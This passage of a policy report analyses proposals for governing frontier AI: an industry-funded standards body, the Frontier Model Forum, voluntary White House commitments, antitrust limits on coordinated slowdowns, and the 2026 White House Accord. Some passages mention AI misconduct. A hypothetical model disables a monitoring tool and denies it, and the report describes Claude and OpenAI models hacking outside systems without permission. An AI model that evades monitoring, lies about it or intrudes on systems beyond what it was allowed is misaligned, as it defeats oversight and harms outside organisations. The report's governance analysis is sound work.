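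The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The labs would help design the early tests. Later the body would write "held-out" tests, which it would keep secret so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

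For example, an imaginary model called Heron scores above the threshold on a hacking benchmark, so it counts as frontier, and its developer gives the body access 30 days before the planned launch. Heron refuses nearly every request for help with a dangerous virus on tests the developer helped design, but it answers one in ten on a held-out set. In a simulated office job, it also switches off a monitoring tool and then denies it. As long as the scheme is voluntary, the developer can fix Heron or launch it on schedule anyway. Under the later rules, Heron could not launch in the United States until it passed. Neither version of the review would stop the developer from using Heron in-house to build its successor.

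That gap also weakens the power to slow development, because a body that sees models only shortly before release would learn late, if at all, that development had become dangerous. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose giving evaluators access to models that the labs use only internally, and Amodei's November principles call for testing to start with training.

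### Objections to the plan

FINRA itself has a mixed record. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and is not neutral.

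The closest parallel Nguyen and co-authors draw is to a worse precedent, the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

The parallel isn't exact, because an issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another, whereas a lab would have only one standards body. But FINRA spreads its costs over roughly 3,000 firms, while an AI body might depend on half a dozen, any of which could hurt it badly by withholding money.

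To limit the labs' influence, Hassabis proposes independent board members, federal supervision and, eventually, tests that the labs had no part in writing. Nguyen and colleagues would go further, spending AI companies' money on shared testing tools and none of it on writing standards. Labs would commit both funds and model access for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. Independent experts are harder to find, because most people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that build them. Google proposes paying market salaries, which would help with hiring but also require more of the industry's money.

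China is a bigger problem for the plan. The body's only leverage over a foreign lab would be access to American customers. That might be enough for a company that wants those customers, and Kahn notes that many countries already rely on the US drug regulator's decisions. But it would not affect a model that a government builds for its own army. It would also do little about a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control.

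That July, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best American models, and President Xi Jinping used a major speech to support China's efforts to shape global rules through its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese labs seem unlikely to slow down at the request of an American body, and Hassabis had said in January that a pause would be useless unless the whole world joined. In his essay, he offers only the hope that an American start would spur other countries to reach a consensus. Google suggests agreements under which other countries would automatically accept a model that the American body had verified. This could work among allies, though Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards.

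It is also unclear whether benchmarks can define danger at all. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon reach the top of any given test, that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and that a certificate describes a system on one day although the system keeps changing. Hassabis has sensible answers to the problem of outdated tests. He would revise them perhaps every quarter, replace those that are no longer useful, and have labs work with the body on critical flaws found after release.

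They don't address a problem with the threshold, which Hassabis wants to keep pace with AI's capabilities. If it rises with the best models, a model that needed testing this year could be exempt next year, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker and probably much cheaper to run. Google's paper handles this better because it would eventually base frontier status on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until then, it would use a placeholder of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, ten times the figure in Anthropic's framework.

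Hassabis also expects labs to want the frontier label, which he called a "prestige kind of asset". That seems plausible while the review is voluntary. But once a failed test can delay a launch, a lab near the frontier threshold would have a reason to score just below it.

### What became of the plan

The proposal was popular at first. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among its supporters, and even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought it better than direct government regulation. Bengio understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear, precise roadmap to a mandatory system. Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would put the new body under the SEC.

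OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

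By the end of the month, the plan no longer included government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. The three companies therefore planned to launch the body themselves by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce these standards.

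The loss of federal supervision is serious because it was one of Hassabis's main answers to the charge that labs would be paying their own examiner. It is also what makes FINRA more than a brokers' association. Without it, the labs' body could still produce good tests, but a lab that failed them would face only its competitors' disapproval, unless the companies gave the body powers over themselves.

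### Elon Musk's referee

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control very powerful AI, and he started the rival lab xAI in 2023. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, he asked for an independent referee who could observe the leading companies and at least "sound the alarm". Such a referee could warn about a model but not stop it, unlike the licensing agency Altman had described to the Senate in May.

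Musk's most convincing show of support for regulation came in August 2024, when he wrote that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill likely to cover xAI. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI because it considered the rest harmful to innovation. That December it sued California over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Musk has mostly accepted rules about catastrophic risk and fought the others.

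In July 2026 Musk called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussion, despite his old fear of Google. In September he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Altman and Hassabis did. But both times he was endorsing someone else's proposal, and it remains unclear whether he thinks his proposed referee should now be able to stop a model.

### Mark Zuckerberg and open release

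Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used to think that as many people as possible should control advanced AI. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that publishing models would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also argued that outsiders could inspect published models, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep small groups of wrongdoers in check. He thought that China's spies could steal closed models, so the main effect of keeping models closed would be to deny them to small companies and universities.

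The argument about concentrated power is good, and it applies to Hassabis's body as well, since a few large labs would pay for it. The safety argument is weaker. It depends on defenders with more computers being able to undo whatever attackers do, which may be true for spam and much of cybersecurity but is doubtful for a pandemic. A developer also can't recall a model that other people have already copied.

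Zuckerberg became more cautious. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. But he did not become more supportive of regulation. The same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and in September it started a political group to back state candidates friendly to the AI industry.

A year later, on 29 September 2026, Meta accepted some outside scrutiny by signing a voluntary accord at the White House, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke there about several layers of auditing and controls and the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for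 the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation.

Each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The timing matters a great deal for a company that publishes its models, because the weights can't be recalled once they are public, whatever a later audit finds.

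## What the companies have agreed among themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft on 26 July 2023, long before the first three companies planned a standards body. This was ten weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The forum's aims were to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support uses of AI such as early cancer detection.

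### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing it to six members, and its *Membership* page still listed only those six in mid-2025. A new member has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, is committed to safety and will contribute to the Forum's work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. In December 2026, a developer would only have to beat the best models already widely deployed in December 2025. The Forum chose this broad definition so that more companies could contribute. Several Chinese labs would probably qualify on capability, but none was a member in mid-2025.

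Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. In 2023 the founders planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. But advisers can't outvote the companies, whereas Hassabis wants a majority of independent members on his proposed body. The Forum doesn't lobby, but it publishes comments on public policy.

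Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is technical, including reports on how to carry out frontier safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies say which capabilities they would consider dangerous and what they would do about them. In October 2023 the Forum announced the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and began with a little over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. Fifteen months later, OpenAI said it would spend about 50,000 times as much on data centres. By March 2026 the Forum had separate workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems and on safety frameworks.

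Its most useful achievement may be a March 2025 agreement in which members promised to tell each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. A trick that gets one company's model to help with a nerve agent often works on competitors' models too, so an early warning from one lab can protect all the labs' customers.

The Forum can't license a model, inspect a lab, fine a member or halt a training run. Its member companies would have to grant it such powers over themselves.

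### The promises of 2023

Five days before announcing the Forum, its founders joined Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection in making eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have people attack their models in search of dangerous flaws, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) described the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

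The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, the same threshold Altman had suggested in the Senate. A company that was behind could therefore have released a new model weaker than GPT-4 that its commitments didn't cover. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

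The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership itself explains a small part of this gap, because one question, worth 3.3 percentage points, was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and being in the Forum usually earned the point. I would not credit the Forum with the rest of the gap, since its members include the richest AI developers, with the most staff to write about safety, and all six had been among the first to sign.

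The companies did worst on protecting their weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three criteria, so the average can't exceed 21%. The companies did best on labelling audio and images, but many earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

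A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may guard its weights well but not disclose how, since the details would help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the design of the commitments, which didn't require anyone to monitor compliance or tell the public what the companies had done. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises.

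### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

None of the eight commitments limited the speed of development. The companies say they can't slow down alone because a competitor would use the time to overtake them. Suppose two labs are equally advanced, and both would rather spend three more months on safety than release their next models now. If only one waits, the other spends those months selling the better model and gains money and recruits, so both release now. An agreement could solve this if each lab could check that the other was waiting. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly for this purpose.

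OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggest that a lab can slow down at least a little on its own, but a year's delay would do it far more harm.

Amodei also thinks companies can improve one another without any agreement. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This should work for practices that attract staff or customers, but a slower release schedule will rarely attract customers. He also admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

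In July 2026 more than 1,200 AI workers signed an open letter in which they asked the US government to help slow AI down. Competing labs would take a legal risk by agreeing on the same timetable, though their workers can safely sign the same letter.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the usual example, but companies can also harm customers by agreeing to produce less or to stop improving their products. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. An agreement among AI labs to delay better models would also hold back improvements, though its aim would be to protect the public.

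Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. A society of engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The labs' case for slowing down together, that competition makes everyone less careful, is close to the engineers' argument. Customers can sue as well as the government, and customers who win can recover three times their losses.

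In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. In September, Amodei wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

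Altman is right about much of safety work. A lab that warns its competitors about a new method of attack doesn't restrict anyone's product. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that they were unlikely to object to properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information, and the Forum's members agreed to share such information without waiting for a waiver. But a joint limit on training or release dates carries much more antitrust risk, and both men support pacing, which may well require such a limit.

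In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the federal government provides better leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A company in that position might well benefit from an agreement that kept competitors from catching up, even if its safety concerns were sincere.

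On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Their case is difficult because, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2007, plaintiffs have had to plausibly allege an agreement, not just that competitors behaved alike. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. An executive is therefore fairly safe endorsing a competitor's call for legislation, but less safe publicly offering to slow down if the others do, because a court could treat the offer as part of a bargain.

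In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell the labs which discussions the government considers acceptable without excusing in advance whatever the labs agree on, though customers could still sue.

A law that made every lab wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's November principles for legislation take this approach. The problem would return if the labs instead adopted OpenAI's two principles from the same month by mutual agreement.

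### The White House Accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, the government itself brought the companies together. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

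The signatories agreed on four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, for dangerous capabilities and for signs that they act against their developers' intentions.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

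The first layer includes a promise to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

The fourth layer addresses a different weakness, which is that executives can dismiss safety warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A safety team that reports to the board can get its warnings acted on despite such executives, if the directors are willing to overrule them.

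The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, Stan reports. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

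These promises are more precise than those of 2023, but their order is odd. An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against, and a board committee could review compliance before anyone has tested those standards. The standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. Of the five dated commitments, the companies have promised to announce only the timetable, so outsiders have much the same problem that Wang and colleagues had.

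Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal duties, so in that respect it is self-regulation. But the president signed it, and a government task force sets its deadlines. The companies also know that the administration can hurt them without a new law, as it did in June when it cut off foreign use of two Anthropic models.

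The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The FTC enforces competition law, so its chairman's involvement may reassure companies that have agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards together, though it gives them no immunity. The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers. It might be able to use that power against a company that advertised an independent audit and never had one, but nobody has yet tested this under the accord.

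Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. This overstates the similarity, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without the employee-like access he wants evaluators to have. On the day he signed, he called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. The companies that signed in 2023 had also meant their promises to last only until regulation replaced them.
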